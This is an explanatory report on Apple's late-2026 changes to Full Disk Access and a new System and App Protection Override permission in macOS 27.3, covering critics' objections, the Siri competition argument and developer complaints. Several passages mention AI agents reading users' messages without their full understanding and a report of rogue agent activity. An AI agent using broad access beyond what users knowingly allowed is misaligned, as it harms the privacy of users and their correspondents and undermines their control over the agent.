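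## October 2026: Apple's announcement and the objections to it

The week after Meta disputed Aten's account, Apple published a two-paragraph post, *Updates to Full Disk Access in macOS*, on its Developer News page. *Apple Is Going to Further Tighten the Screws on Full Disk Access* (Gruber, 2026) reproduced it in full. Apple promised new controls on Full Disk Access but did not describe them. For the next six weeks, Mac developers and commentators argued about what Apple might do and whom it would hurt.

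### Apple's argument

Apple began its announcement by saying that, to let backup apps work, Full Disk Access "largely sidesteps" the macOS controls that protect users' private data. Apple's earlier reasoning had also covered disk-management tools.

Apple then accused "some developers" of using the permission in ways that could put users at risk. It wrote that they were exposing files, mail, messages and browsing history "without users' full knowledge and understanding". Apple did not claim that any app had gained access without permission. Jeff Johnson, the developer who had tried to reproduce Aten's experience, recorded Muse's first launch. In the passage Tsai quotes, Johnson confirms that users have to turn on the permission themselves for Muse, as for any other app.

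So the user already had to act, but she might not have understood what she was agreeing to. Tsai partly blames Apple, whose wording in System Settings he finds unclear. macOS also has no standard prompt for this permission, so most of what a user reads during setup comes from the app that wants the access. Many apps that don't seem to need the whole disk ask for it anyway, so a dishonest one would not stand out.

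Apple also wrote that when an app gets access to a user's communications, the people she communicates with can lose their privacy too. Critics of OpenAI's Messages plugin had made this point in August. But Apple's remedy does little for these people, because it requires confirmation only from the Mac's owner.

Heer replied that Apple's own iCloud has a similar weakness. By default, a device backup includes the user's Messages history in a form that Apple can decrypt. Users can prevent this by turning on Advanced Data Protection, but their messages are also in the backups of the people they write to, who may not have turned it on. A stored backup is less intrusive than an agent that reads conversations and acts on them, but in both cases one person's settings affect the privacy of other people's messages.

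Apple promised to introduce "additional controls" so that users who "genuinely wish" to give an app such access could do so only with "very explicit user action". Reuters described this as a plan to make it more obvious when AI agents ask for all the data on a Mac, but Apple's wording covered any app that requested the permission. Bloomberg's *Apple to Tighten Mac Data Controls in Guard Against AI Agents* (2026) reported the promise as a warning about third-party software, including agents.

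Apple said it was acting because the risks of such broad access "will grow substantially" as AI agents become "increasingly capable and autonomous". Full Disk Access itself had not become more powerful. Apple cited no incidents or figures to support its forecast.

*Apple is changing Full Disk Access in macOS* (Moren, 2026) helps to explain what might have changed. Moren compares giving an agent Full Disk Access to giving it power of attorney, because the agent can then act for the user without her full knowledge, at least until afterwards. He also expects more agents to ask for it, since requesting the whole disk once is easier for their makers than requesting each store of data separately, particularly when users are tired of permission dialogs. Heer linked to a 1 October news report that OpenAI had alerted more than 100 groups to rogue activity by AI agents.

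### What Apple left out

Apple did not name an app, give a date or describe a design. Gruber thought the post was clearly a response to Muse and other agents, including Claude, xAI's Grok Bot and OpenAI's Dots. Guy English, whom Tsai quotes, found it "pretty obvious" that something like this would follow the news about Muse. Reuters also connected the announcement to Aten's complaint, but Apple declined to comment beyond its post.

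The timing makes it likely that Muse contributed to Apple's changes, but it can't be the whole explanation. Apple had been closing other routes to private data in macOS 27 since June, three months before Muse existed. Apple came closest to confirming a link in November, after journalists published their tests of Muse's access to messages. Apple said in response that a macOS update had added permissions aimed at agents.

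Apple had not shared a design, so people guessed at what would change. *Apple Announces Plan to Impose New Full Disk Access Controls* (Voorhees, 2026) described two possibilities. Apple might only make users go through more steps, or it might restrict the kinds of app that could have the permission at all. Heer doubted the first. He wrote that a sterner dialog box was possible, but he saw no reason for Apple to announce so small a change in advance.

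Gruber worried about how often he would have to give permission, because several of his apps need Full Disk Access to work properly, and having to approve each action by hand would severely hamper them. In a passage Tsai quotes, Ben Lovejoy recalled that Apple had already made users confirm screen recording permission every week and after every restart in macOS 15. Lovejoy accepted that dangerous permissions should carry very strong warnings, but he told Apple not to repeat that mistake.

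Developers of backup software were uneasy too, even though backup was the one use Apple had described as legitimate. Dave Nanian, one of these developers, called the post "ominous news for backup programs" and complained that the permission was already hard enough to turn on.

### Apps other than backup tools

Voorhees called Apple's description of the permission "nonsense". He checked the list of apps with Full Disk Access on his own MacBook Pro and found that only a handful were backup programs. Others included the launcher Alfred; Bloom, which replaces the Mac's file browser; and Hazel, which files documents automatically. The list also included two of Apple's own apps, the image editor Pixelmator Pro and TestFlight, which installs test versions of other apps.

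Heer had given the permission to disk utilities, Terminal and the design program Sketch because he did not want prompts from them as he moved around his drives. Moren found that three apps had it on his MacBook Air: Terminal, the text editor BBEdit and the backup program SuperDuper. On his Mac mini, SpamSieve, Apple's Shortcuts and the security tool KnockKnock also had it. He trusted these programs because of their long history and because they needed the access to work well, or at all.

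These lists show which apps have the permission, but not whether they need it. The list on Voorhees's Mac also includes an American football game, *Madden NFL 27 Arcade Edition*, which has no obvious need to read his mail. If an experienced reviewer has given a game access to the whole disk, that lends some support to Apple's concern that people grant the permission too readily.

Tsai better explains why apps need Full Disk Access, because he writes them. All but one of his apps use it. He says that without it they would be much worse to use or would lose key features, and that he doesn't use it to make them easier to write. Often an app needs only some particular data, but macOS has no working official way to provide it, so Full Disk Access is the only way to get it.

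That suggests a narrower permission would help a spam filter such as Tsai's, which needs only the user's mail, but would be of little use to a backup program or a disk cleaner, which works across the whole disk. Tsai pointed out that developers had filed many reports about such problems since Apple introduced the existing permission eight years earlier, and that it had hardly changed. He expected a clearer request for consent to help, but called the plan a "bandaid".

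He also wanted users to be able to check what an app had done. If an app asks for Full Disk Access to read a user's mail and then interferes with her Time Machine backup, macOS gives her no way to find out. A warning beforehand cannot solve this because it only describes what the app could do with the permission.

Voorhees still agreed with Apple about agents, calling its concerns "well-founded" and writing that agents pose risks if people don't take common-sense steps to limit their access. But he objected that the remedy might damage apps that have nothing to do with AI. He and his colleague Federico Viticci devoted a podcast episode to this, and Voorhees's notes in *Full Disk Access in the Age of Agents* add the disk-space viewer DaisyDisk and the cleaner CleanMyMac to the list of utilities that rely on the permission. When the change reached testers in November, any kind of app could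 still ask for Full Disk Access.

### Whether an agent should have this access at all

Howard Oakley, who writes The Eclectic Light Company, published an article on privacy and AI agents on 6 October. He wrote that Full Disk Access gives apps and services access to "all our most sensitive secrets" and asked whether users should grant it to agents such as Muse.

Gruber's answer depended on the user. He estimated that there are around 150 million Mac users and argued that most have little technical knowledge. Many use a Mac only because it can do something an iPad cannot, such as run the full version of a web browser. They respond to permission requests as they learned to on their phones, where they can agree to everything Muse requests without exposing their email or encrypted messages. Doing the same on a Mac gives Muse access to almost everything on the startup disk.

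Gruber argued that such users assume Apple would not let them allow anything truly dangerous, and that they blame Apple when they discover that Muse is reading their conversations. He suspected that they were calling Apple and queuing in its shops to complain, but he had no evidence, and he asked Apple's retail staff to tell him in confidence whether this was happening.

Gruber did not want Apple to remove the permission. He hoped that people who knew what they were doing could accept a "sufficiently scary warning" and then use their Macs much as before. He was reassured that Apple's own engineers also need powerful, dangerous tools.

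Moren reached a similar position from his own habits. He once granted permissions freely, but he began to question them as Apple added more specific ones, and he now refuses requests unless he clearly understands the reason for them. He saw a good argument for protecting Full Disk Access further, but doubted how far anyone can protect users from themselves. In a footnote, he wondered whether Apple should have a programme for trusted developers.

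Tsai objected that a warning does not help users who want what the agent offers. In October, users had to give Muse Full Disk Access before it could search their mail or messages, and those who did so despite a scarier warning would be just as exposed as before. Tsai suspected that such a warning might mainly shift the blame from Apple to users who later regretted their choice.

Tsai's criticism assumed that Apple would change the warning but not the permission. Letting users choose what to share would give them an alternative to refusing the agent altogether. He thought Apple should have offered that choice, especially because it was discouraging people from using agents that compete with its own assistant.

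### Siri AI and the competition objection

Siri AI, the assistant built into macOS 27, needs much of the same information as Muse or ChatGPT. To find out when a user's sister arrives, for example, it has to look through the user's messages and mail. But Apple did not make it ask for Full Disk Access. *macOS 27.3’s Full Disk Access Changes Are Better Than I Feared* (Heer, Tsai and Viticci, 2026) describes the following differences.

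| | Siri AI | Another company's agent |
|---|---|---|
| Access at the start | Can use data from the user's apps | Cannot read protected data |
| How the user changes this | Excludes the apps she wants to keep private | Turns on Full Disk Access |
| Appears in the Full Disk Access list | No | Yes |
| Turning it off | No single switch for all of Apple's AI features | Turns off the permission or removes the app |

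People tend to keep default settings, and by default Siri can search a user's messages while a rival agent cannot. Any extra step or warning that applies only to the rival puts it at a further disadvantage.

Heer set out the argument on 4 October. Siri has had special access since Apple built it into the iPhone 4S, when it could already send and read messages. Heer argued that even a capable agent from a company he trusted, which he said would be almost any company before Meta, would struggle to compete with an assistant built into the system. It would be harder still if Apple weakened the one permission that gives such an agent comparable access.

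He added that Siri does not have to compete for users. Apple doesn't offer it on other companies' devices, and on Apple's own devices no other assistant has the same place in the system, so he estimates that Siri's share at that level is "basically 100%." He believes the lack of competition has harmed users, because Siri was "awful for a decade" and would probably have improved sooner if people could have replaced it.

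The last step is more convincing for the iPhone than for the Mac. Since 2018, a company building a better Mac assistant could have asked users for Full Disk Access, yet Siri was no better on the Mac than on the iPhone. The technology may not have existed until recently, or companies may have seen little point in building an assistant that couldn't also work on users' phones. Either way, the Mac's rules can't have been the main obstacle. They could become one now that capable agents exist and depend on Full Disk Access.

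Heer wrote that he did not think Apple's reason for restricting Full Disk Access was to preserve Siri's dominance. He objected to the effect of the restriction, which would be the same even if Apple cared only about privacy. He was also concerned that owners of large platforms could use privacy and security arguments to limit competition.

Tsai wrote that Apple's approach seemed like expecting people in the 1990s to stay on eWorld, Apple's online service, instead of downloading Netscape, the browser that took many of them onto the open web. He conceded that the web was not entirely safe and that he had liked eWorld, but he thought this was a poor strategy.

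The dispute resumed in November, when Apple released the first test version with the new warnings. Mark Gurman, a journalist who covers Apple, argued on X that it was convenient for Apple to discourage users from giving other companies' agents this access when Siri AI had equivalent capabilities. Viticci said he was "somewhat sympathetic" to this argument and pointed out that Siri AI does not go through the same steps.

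But Viticci did not think this made the change a bad one. He thought Apple was entitled to design its own security warnings, and Full Disk Access was not going away. Experienced users could click through the warnings and give Codex or Claude access to the whole disk, while others could use a new option to limit an app to particular folders. He suggested that the option might even help Apple's competitors, because people who don't trust Meta or OpenAI with everything might install those companies' agents if macOS could confine them. He acknowledged that this depends on the companies supporting the option.

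Heer (2026), in *Apple Previews Restrictions to Full Disk Access Coming in MacOS*, admitted that he had not thought of it that way, and considered the choice of folders an improvement. He still expected some information to be unavailable without Full Disk Access, and an agent that needed it would have to show users the most alarming warnings. Since Siri offered similar help with no setup, Heer asked why most people would take that risk.

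He and Viticci were making predictions about different users. People who want an agent but hesitate to trust it may welcome a way to limit it, as Viticci expects, while people with no strong preference may see the warning and settle for Siri. Whether the change helps or harms Apple's competitors will probably depend on which group is larger, and neither he nor Viticci had figures on that.

### The case for treating Siri differently

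Apple makes the operating system that stores and displays everything on the Mac, so a user who lets Siri read her messages is relying on a company she already has to trust. Letting Muse read them means trusting a second company. Heer accepted part of this reasoning, writing that it made sense for Apple to trust its own software and that users had agreed to Apple's licence and privacy policy.

Apple has also published guarantees about how it handles requests to Siri. Some requests run on the Mac, and others go to Private Cloud Compute, a set of Apple servers designed to use a person's data only to answer the request and to keep no copy afterwards. Oakley examined the system in September and described how it keeps requests to Siri AI private.

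Users can check some of this for themselves in macOS's Apple Intelligence Reports, which Oakley considers the most important and detailed record of what the AI features have done. The reports partly provide the kind of record Tsai wanted for apps with Full Disk Access. Oakley found them so frustrating to read that he wrote an app, AIRer, to extract the useful parts and display them legibly. To examine one of the more technical records, he had to set up a virtual Mac, change its security settings and work out his own command.

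These guarantees mainly cover where data goes and who can see it, but Apple said it introduced the new controls because agents were becoming more capable and autonomous. A private server does not prevent an assistant from misunderstanding a request or messaging the wrong person. Apple could answer that Siri AI currently does less on its own than Muse, but that may change. In November Heer cited a press report that Apple was exploring how to turn Siri AI into an agent resembling OpenAI's Dots. If Apple does so, the risk it described in October will also apply to its own assistant.

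Apple could treat Siri and other companies' agents alike without putting Siri behind the same warning. It could list Siri AI beside other apps with broad access, or let users give another company's agent the same access to selected apps that Siri has. The list would help users compare Siri's access with that of other apps. Giving other agents the same access would do more for competition, but Apple would have to trust the other company's handling of the data or set conditions for it.

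### Who should set the rules

Heer's broader complaint was that Apple should not have to make this decision. In his view, platform owners are playing a regulatory role that belongs to lawmakers. He wrote that people should not have to worry that giving Full Disk Access to a well-known company's software will have a result "indistinguishable from malware". He blames the companies that collect the data and the weak laws that let them.

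He recalled Path, a social network whose iPhone app was found in 2012 to be uploading users' address books without asking. A permission prompt can stop an app from reading contacts, but once the user agrees, it doesn't limit what the company does with them. The same is true of Full Disk Access. A law could limit what Meta may keep, or how it may use a message from someone who never agreed to its terms, but macOS cannot enforce those limits once the message is on Meta's servers.

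A law could also apply to Apple. If Apple writes the rules for agents on the Mac, it decides how much access its competitors get, so Heer's worry about self-interest applies even if the rules are sensible. Moren's proposed programme for trusted developers has the same drawback, since Apple would presumably choose which developers to trust.

However, Apple can act faster than legislators usually do. It had a test version of its new controls ready about six weeks after the announcement. Technical controls also work against people who ignore the law, such as malware developers. Heer's argument is strongest against relying on Apple alone, because Apple can control whether an app reaches the data, while the law can govern what a company does with it afterwards.

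Lawmakers may not want less access, either. Gruber noted that the European Union wants to use its Digital Markets Act, a competition law for large platforms, to make Apple open the iPhone to the kind of access that apps can already get on a Mac. Heer mentioned that the European Commission calls such platform owners "gatekeepers". Neither cited a response from the Commission to the Mac announcement. If regulators forced Apple to open the iPhone in this way, iPhone users would face the same decision about agents that Mac users face now.

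## November 2026: The new permission screens in macOS 27.3 beta

Apple released the design to developers on 16 November, in the second beta of macOS 27.3. Part of it was already known from *macOS could make Full Disk Access harder for apps to get* (Chawake, 2026), which had reported six days earlier, based on beta code, that apps might stop appearing automatically in the Full Disk Access list. A public beta followed on 19 November, according to *Apple Releases Second Public Betas of iOS 27.3, macOS 27.3, and More* (Levytam, 2026).

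Apple described the change on its Developer News page and in a support page for users. It affects two permissions: Full Disk Access, and Device Control and Data Access, which lets an app operate other apps. With both, a user can now give an app only part of the access it asks for, and giving it everything takes many more clicks. Apple wrote that before users grant such access, they should understand that it "puts all of the data on their Mac at risk".

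### Granting Full Disk Access

The settings page now describes Full Disk Access as meant only for apps that need to copy or scan all of a user's data, such as backup and security software. This is a little broader than October's announcement, which mentioned only backup apps, but it still leaves out most of the launchers, file organisers and spam filters that people listed in reply.

Tsai (2026), in *Full Disk Access in macOS 27.3*, and Heer describe the new screens. Together their accounts give this sequence for a user who wants an app to have the whole disk:

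1. She opens the Full Disk Access page in System Settings and clicks the + button.
2. She finds the app on her disk and selects it.
3. A dialog warns her that the Mac will "no longer be able to keep your data private and secure" if she lets the app bypass system protections. The default button is Choose Folders. The others are Bypass System Protections and Cancel.
4. She clicks Bypass System Protections. A second screen shows three statements about what the app will be able to do, each with its own OK button in red.
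5. She clicks all three. Only then does a further button, Turn On Full Disk Access, become active. It is red too.
6. She clicks it, enters her password and clicks Modify Settings.

Even the first two steps are new for most people, who used to find the app already on the list. Tsai found that apps no longer seem to appear there on their own, as Chawake's report had suggested. Many developers had told their users to drag the app's icon into the list, which was easier than finding it in an Open window, but Apple has removed that method too.

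The three statements cover the user's messages, emails and photos, and the possibility that the app could "browse as you", including on bank and medical sites. The last probably refers to the files a browser uses to keep people logged in. A program that copies these files may be able to open the same accounts without a password.

The new screens improve on the old switch, which a user could turn on without confirming that she understood what it covered. If Jason Aten did turn on Full Disk Access for Muse without realising that it included his conversations, the second screen would have made him click OK beside a statement about his messages. Heer compares the three buttons to initialling each paragraph of a legal document. He also thinks the screen makes the app requesting access look like malware.

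As before, the app cannot open the dialog or add a line explaining why it needs the data. macOS shows users what they would be exposing, but they have to read the app's own instructions to find out what they would get in return.

### Choosing folders instead

The Return key activates the default button in a Mac dialog, so a user who hurries past the first warning now ends up choosing folders. Under the old system, a user in a hurry turned on the switch and gave access to the whole disk.

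After clicking Choose Folders, the user picks the protected folders that the app may open. According to Apple's support page, the rest of the user's data stays behind the system's protections. macOS could already store permissions for single folders. The Eclectic Light Company's *Gaining access to privacy-protected folders* (2025) explains that these appeared under Files & Folders in the settings, while access to the whole disk had its own page. In beta 2, that page offers access to chosen folders before access to the whole disk.

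Suppose a user wants an agent to sort her invoices. She can give it access to her Documents and Downloads folders without giving it access to her mail or the Messages database. But an agent without a sandbox can still read any other folder that macOS doesn't protect.

She also has to know what the agent needs. That is easy with invoices, but much harder with an app that keeps its data somewhere in the Library folder, which most people never open. Apple advises anyone who isn't sure which folders to choose to contact the app's developer. In beta 2, an app could not request particular folders itself, but Apple began to address this in the next beta with a permission called Private Folders, according to Pandey.

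### Reminders after the permission is on

Once an app has Full Disk Access, the Files & Folders page permanently shows an exclamation mark and a red stop sign beside that app. Viticci also reports, based on a screenshot by the tester Max Weinbach, that macOS keeps a list of the apps with this access in the menu bar. Previously, users had to check the settings page to see which apps had it.

The list could help someone who granted the permission months ago and forgot about it, but it wouldn't show what the app has done since. An agent that has never opened her messages would look the same in the menu bar as one that copied them all last night. Tsai had asked in October for a way to check what an app did with its access, and beta 2 doesn't provide one.

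### Splitting the permission to control other apps

In macOS 27.2, Device Control and Data Access, formerly called Accessibility, was a single switch. *macOS 27.3 Bringing New Privacy and Full Disk Access Controls* (Hackett, 2026) quotes 9to5Mac's report that Apple warned the switch let an app read and send email, edit contacts and photos, monitor the keyboard, track websites, record the screen and control any other app.

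Beta 2 splits it in two:

- **Accessibility** is now only for assistive technology, such as screen readers and voice control. Apple decides which apps qualify by means of an entitlement.
- **System and App Protection Override** is for any other app that needs to get past macOS's protections to control apps or automate tasks. An agent that clicks and types in other programs belongs here.

The split lets Apple make one group's screens more alarming without frightening a blind user who is trying to set up a screen reader.

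For System and App Protection Override, the user can choose which apps the requesting app may control. If she instead lets the app bypass system protections, it can control the entire Mac. According to Apple's support page, it can then also see every window, including those in the background, and record every keystroke. Heer writes that to grant this access, a user has to accept the same statements as for Full Disk Access, plus another acknowledging that the app can control the computer and "read and monitor everything".

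The names are easy to mix up. Bypass System Protections is a button that appears when a user grants Full Disk Access. System and App Protection Override is a separate permission with its own page. Clicking the button for Full Disk Access gives an app access to the user's files but does not allow it to press keys in other programs.

### Being asked every time

A user can also require an app to ask permission each time it needs access, instead of granting access indefinitely. These recurring prompts are optional, unlike the weekly screen recording prompts in macOS 15, which Ben Lovejoy had warned Apple in October not to repeat.

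The option's usefulness will depend on the kind of agent. One more click hardly matters to a user who is watching ChatGPT fill in a form. But an agent that works while its user is asleep would presumably have to wait until morning for an answer, and some of the appeal of products like Muse is that they keep working without their owner.

### The menu bar indicator

When an app uses System and App Protection Override to control another app, an indicator appears in the menu bar. Hackett suggests that Apple had ChatGPT and Claude in mind. The indicator makes sense for agents, since a user may have no other sign that software is clicking through her mail.

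Early testers disliked the reminder more than anything else in the release. *Apple splits Mac app permissions fearing overreaching AI agents* (Pogorelec, 2026) collected complaints from Reddit that it appears whenever an app uses this level of control and that nobody could find a way to dismiss it. One tester accepted the need for warnings but called this one "super annoying", especially for programs they had approved long ago, such as window managers.

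Some ordinary utilities control other apps all day. iTouch.hu's *Új Adatvédelmi Beállítások a macOS 27.3 Beta 2-ben* (2026), a post on a small Hungarian blog, gives Scroll Reverser, which changes the direction of scrolling, and the automation tool Keyboard Maestro as examples. When either is running, the indicator is almost always visible. If that is right, the Mac's owner can't tell by glancing at the indicator that an agent has started work. The post predicts that Apple will change the feature in response to complaints. Viticci mentions reports of a Terminal command that turns the indicator off, which would help people who know how to use Terminal.

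### An example: Mail but not Messages

9to5Mac's example of the new choice is a user who lets an app control Mail but not Messages. Take the woman from the first section, who wants an agent to find out when her sister's train arrives. She is happy for it to look through her email but regards her texts as private. The agent works by operating other apps, so she needs System and App Protection Override:

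1. She opens that page in System Settings and selects the agent.
2. The Mac offers her a choice between particular apps and bypassing system protections. She chooses particular apps.
3. She selects Mail, leaves Messages out, and confirms.

The agent can now open Mail and search for the booking. It will find the arrival time if her sister forwarded the confirmation by email, but not if she sent it by text. To add the arrival to her calendar, the agent also needs to control the calendar app, which she would have to select. People will discover missing permissions when a task fails, and some will probably respond by granting access to everything.

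Under macOS 27.2, the same woman had one switch that covered both Mail and Messages. The table compares the number of clicks, starting from the right settings page and excluding password entry. The macOS 27.2 counts are for an app that was already on the list. The beta 2 figures for control of other apps are estimates, based on the assumption that those screens follow the same pattern as the Full Disk Access screens.

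| What she grants | macOS 27.2 | macOS 27.3 beta 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Control of Mail only | Not possible with this permission | 5 or 6 |
| Control of every app | 1 | About 9 |
| Access to the whole disk | 1 | 8 |

The old figure for the whole disk matches ESET's instructions to customers for macOS 14 to 26, which are to open the Full Disk Access page and click the switch beside each part of the product. In beta 2, eight clicks still take less than a minute. The bigger change is that the narrow permission is now quicker to grant than access to the whole disk. In macOS 27.2, a careful user had to refuse the agent altogether or rely on whatever limits its maker had built in.

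Users could already let an agent send scripting commands to Mail but not to Messages. System and App Protection Override extends this app-by-app choice to agents that use the mouse and keyboard, as many of the new ones do.

The limit controls which apps the agent can use but not what it does in them, so an agent allowed to use Mail to look for a booking can presumably also send or delete email. The limit also doesn't cover files. If the woman had already given the agent Full Disk Access, it could read the Messages database even if Messages wasn't on her list of apps. To keep her texts private, she has to check both the app list and the Full Disk Access page, and choosing Mail on the first wouldn't remind her to check the second.

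### Who keeps the old screens

The new screens appear only for new requests, so the many apps that users approved before the update keep their permissions. A user who gave Muse access to the whole disk in September will not have to confirm it, and will not see the statement about her messages unless she removes the permission and grants it again. She may notice the agent in the menu bar list. The tester who complained about window managers had approved them before the update, so the indicator seems to cover old permissions too.

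This matters most for Terminal, because command-line agents generally use its permissions. A programmer who gave Terminal Full Disk Access years ago can install a new agent there without seeing any of the new screens. Most people who use command-line agents are experienced, but these agents are also some of the most capable.

New installations of certain apps also keep the simple choice from before macOS 27.3, to allow the app or not. This requires an entitlement, which developers of disk backup software can request for Full Disk Access and developers of assistive technology can request for Accessibility. Pogorelec reports that apps Apple already knows keep their existing behaviour without an entitlement for now, and that Apple promised further details.

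The text in System Settings lists both backup and security software as proper uses of Full Disk Access, but Apple's post offers the entitlement only for disk backup. Apple may have included the established antivirus products among the apps it knows. Otherwise, their new customers will have to accept three red warnings to install them.

### The same rules for every app

The new controls don't depend on whether an app uses AI. Apple distinguishes apps by purpose, treating backup and assistive technology differently from everything else, so Muse gets the same screens as a spam filter from 2002. Even so, MacRumors headlined its article *macOS 27.3 Warns Against Giving AI Apps Full Mac Control* (2026), and Viticci wrote that the change was "mostly" about agents.

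A test for whether an app is an AI agent would have been hard to write and easy to evade. A notes app can become an agent in its next update if its developer connects it to a model, and a dishonest developer would deny having done so. The danger Apple described also comes from the access itself, because a program with no AI in it can copy a mail database too.

The new screens also appear for harmless utilities. Heer gives the example of Unclack, a small app that mutes the microphone while its user types. To do that, it has to monitor every key press, as a program that steals passwords would. Heer supposes Apple would say it has no good automatic way to tell the two apart, which is probably true. He thinks the screens could stop some less informed users from doing something dangerous, but worries that showing them for normal utilities will weaken the warning. Someone who has accepted the Mac's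 most serious warnings to use Unclack may take them less seriously when they appear for an agent.

### The October critics think again

Several of the people who had worried in October were relieved within a day. On 16 November, while still installing the beta, John Gruber wrote that the changes removed his fear that Apple would "over-tighten the screws". He thought they gave users more control over their Macs. In a second post (Tsai quotes both), he called the new version "a very considered design" and said the earlier settings were slapdash by comparison.

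Viticci had feared that Apple would abolish Full Disk Access, but he now considered the new system better than the old one, despite "a few additional buttons". Hackett also thought Apple had found "a solid balance". Chris Gervais, whom Tsai quotes, was delighted that the dialog was wide, with its buttons side by side, after years of narrow ones that looked as if they belonged on a phone.

Most of this relief is that Apple did not remove the permission, reserve it for backup apps or make people confirm it every week, all of which were reasonable fears in October. But Gruber and Viticci were never likely to misunderstand Full Disk Access. Their approval is good evidence that the new screens leave experts free to work, but it doesn't tell us much about how the screens affect the people Gruber described in October, who agree to every request on their devices.

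Dave Nanian, who had called the announcement ominous for backup programs, reacted with relief. He didn't think the change affected his own program, SuperDuper, which was working on his Mac, and he wrote that the additional controls applied to things other than Full Disk Access. That doesn't fit the screens that Tsai and Heer describe. Most likely, Nanian never saw those screens because SuperDuper is one of the apps Apple already knows, or because it still had its permission from before the update. The developer of a new backup program can't count on either and would have to request the entitlement. Tsai couldn't tell whether the entitlement only skips some of the warnings or whether parts of a backup program might stop working without it.

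## December 2026: Developers' objections and the Private Folders permission

Most apps don't qualify for the backup or assistive technology entitlements, so their developers have to get new users through the beta 2 screens. On 17 November, the day after that beta appeared, Tsai published a long list of problems with the screens. Less than three weeks later, Apple addressed his main complaint in the third beta, which lets an app request access to particular private folders, such as the user's mail folder, without requesting access to the whole disk.

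### No way to request a folder

Beta 2 let users limit an app to chosen folders, but the app could not tell macOS which folders it needed or find out which ones it could access. Developers had to write instructions for users to follow in System Settings, which Tsai pointed out took even more steps than before. Apple's *If an app asks for Full Disk Access* tells users to check those instructions before choosing folders, and to wait if they are still unsure.

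An app can test its access by trying to open a file in each folder, but this is clumsy. In a folder such as Documents, the attempt may itself trigger a prompt.

Tsai also disliked having to add apps to the Full Disk Access list by hand, without being able to drag and drop them. However, macOS may still list some apps in advance. C-Command's *Granting Full Disk Access*, from the manual for Tsai's disk image program DropDMG, still tells users of macOS 27.3 to look for the app in the list first and click the + button only if it is missing.

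The manual also says that access to a single folder may be enough for some jobs, but that macOS limits how many folders an app can read this way. Making a disk image of the whole Library folder, or even of some of its larger subfolders, requires giving DropDMG Full Disk Access.

For those users, the manual's instructions include "Click all three OK buttons", without describing the three statements. Apple wanted people to consider each one. But a developer whose app needs the access, and who can't explain why in the dialog, has good reason to write instructions that get customers past it quickly.

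### Too many combinations

Kevin Grant, whom Tsai quotes, objected that the new choices make apps hard to test. An app that needs one folder has to handle two cases, because the user can allow or deny access. Each additional folder doubles the number of cases, so five folders give 32 and ten give 1,024.

Many of these combinations differ only in whether some minor feature works, but others could mislead the user. Suppose an agent can read a user's mail but not her Downloads folder, where she saved her train ticket. It may find the booking and wrongly report that she has no ticket. Apple told developers to make sure their apps "gracefully handle" limited access. Grant doubted that many apps would handle every combination, or that users would understand the consequences of their choices.

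He wanted the app to work out which combinations it needs, "ideally one", and present them to the user in terms she can understand. That would be easier to test and use. But a greedy developer could declare that the one combination his app needs is everything, so the user would still need a way to refuse part of it.

### Read-only access and the developer's reasons

Tsai also wanted a read-only option. As a user, he is more comfortable sharing data with an app that can't damage it. He worries less about apps reading his files, because he uses the firewall Little Snitch to stop most of them from sending anything over the network. As a developer, he doesn't want to ask for more access than he needs, which might frighten the user.

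Read-only access would suit an agent that only has to look something up, such as a train time. It would prevent the agent from deleting mail by mistake, but it wouldn't keep the mail private. Tsai's other precaution, blocking network access, doesn't work for an agent whose model runs on a company's servers, because the agent is useless without a connection.

Another omission was a purpose string, a short explanation that a developer writes and macOS displays in a permission prompt. Jason Anthony Guy, also quoted by Tsai, thought Apple would probably add one, though it might be redundant if Apple expects developers to give their reasons during setup. An explanation during setup isn't quite equivalent, because the user may have forgotten it by the time she reaches the red buttons, and the dialog lists only the risks. A dishonest developer could lie in either place.

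### When the permission records fail

Finer permissions are only useful if macOS records them reliably, and Tsai's customers regularly report that it doesn't. Some add an app to the Full Disk Access list and never see it appear there. Tsai's test Mac has several copies of one of his apps, and he couldn't tell them apart in the Files & Folders list. The order changed whenever he clicked on something, and removing one copy removed the others.

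Tsai's post and the DropDMG manual suggest a series of increasingly drastic repairs:

1. Restart the Mac and add the app again.
2. Enter `tccutil reset SystemPolicyAllFiles` in Terminal, which resets the records for Full Disk Access.
3. Reset all of the app's permissions with a similar command, then grant each of them again. Tsai offers this as a guess for permissions to single folders.
4. Start the Mac in Recovery mode, turn off System Integrity Protection and repair the records from there. The user then has to re-enter every permission for every app.
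5. Reinstall macOS.

Apple doesn't document the command in step 2, and according to Tsai, it last updated the `tccutil` manual page in 2012. These repairs also create security risks. Step 4 requires the user to turn off the protection for system files, and following steps 2 and 3 gets people used to pasting commands from a website into Terminal, which is how ClickFix attacks work.

Even a working list can be incomplete, because it leaves out access by intent. The Eclectic Light Company found in April that an app with such access could keep reading a folder that the settings showed as blocked, and described this as a feature, not a bug. If macOS 27.3 works the same way, an agent may still have access to Documents after a user removes the folder from its list. The access lasts until the user resets the app's permissions in Terminal and restarts. In *Privacy & Security Settings Don't Show Intent-Based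 Access*, Tsai reported that he more often had the opposite problem, with macOS repeatedly asking him to give the same apps access to Documents.

Howard Oakley wrote about the new design on 18 November. In his summary of that article, in The Eclectic Light Company's *TCC*, he questioned whether it makes Full Disk Access "more finely granular, and easier for the user to get right". By Tsai's account, beta 2 seems to have made access more granular but no easier to get right, because users still had to work out which of the smaller pieces an app needed. On 22 November, in The Eclectic Light Company's *golden gate*, Oakley complained that setting up an app is too often "a series of skirmishes with privacy settings". He wanted Apple to improve those settings and balance them across all apps, whoever the developer is.

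### Apps that control other apps

Developers objected at least as strongly to System and App Protection Override. *System & App Protection Override* (Tsai, 2026) quotes the developer Wojciech Kulik, who counted nine clicks to grant the permission in full and called some of the dialog's statements misleading or false. Kulik accepted that the permission is dangerous, but he objected that the dialog frightens people without clearly explaining what the permission is for, and that developers cannot ask for less access.

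Maccy, a free clipboard manager, for example, needs the permission only to simulate Command-V, the keyboard shortcut for pasting, because macOS offers apps no other way to paste. Its developer has found this hard to explain to non-technical users for eight years, and he expects more complaints starting with macOS 27.3.

Beta 2 lets the user choose which apps another app may control. This setting is designed for programs that do many things in a few apps, so it doesn't suit Maccy, which needs to do one harmless thing in every app. Remote desktop software has a similar problem, since its purpose is to operate the whole Mac remotely. Matt Ronge complained that the dialog makes such apps "look like malware". He understood that Apple was targeting agents such as Muse and Dots, but felt that it had unintentionally harmed other developers.

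Tsai found the settings confusing. The full permission seems to include Full Disk Access, because its dialog lists the same data, but he concluded that it probably doesn't. Apple had also promised a "single method" for granting permissions. Tsai had hoped this meant that an app could ask for everything it needs in one dialog, but apps still have to send the user to separate pages for automation, Bluetooth, folders and so on.

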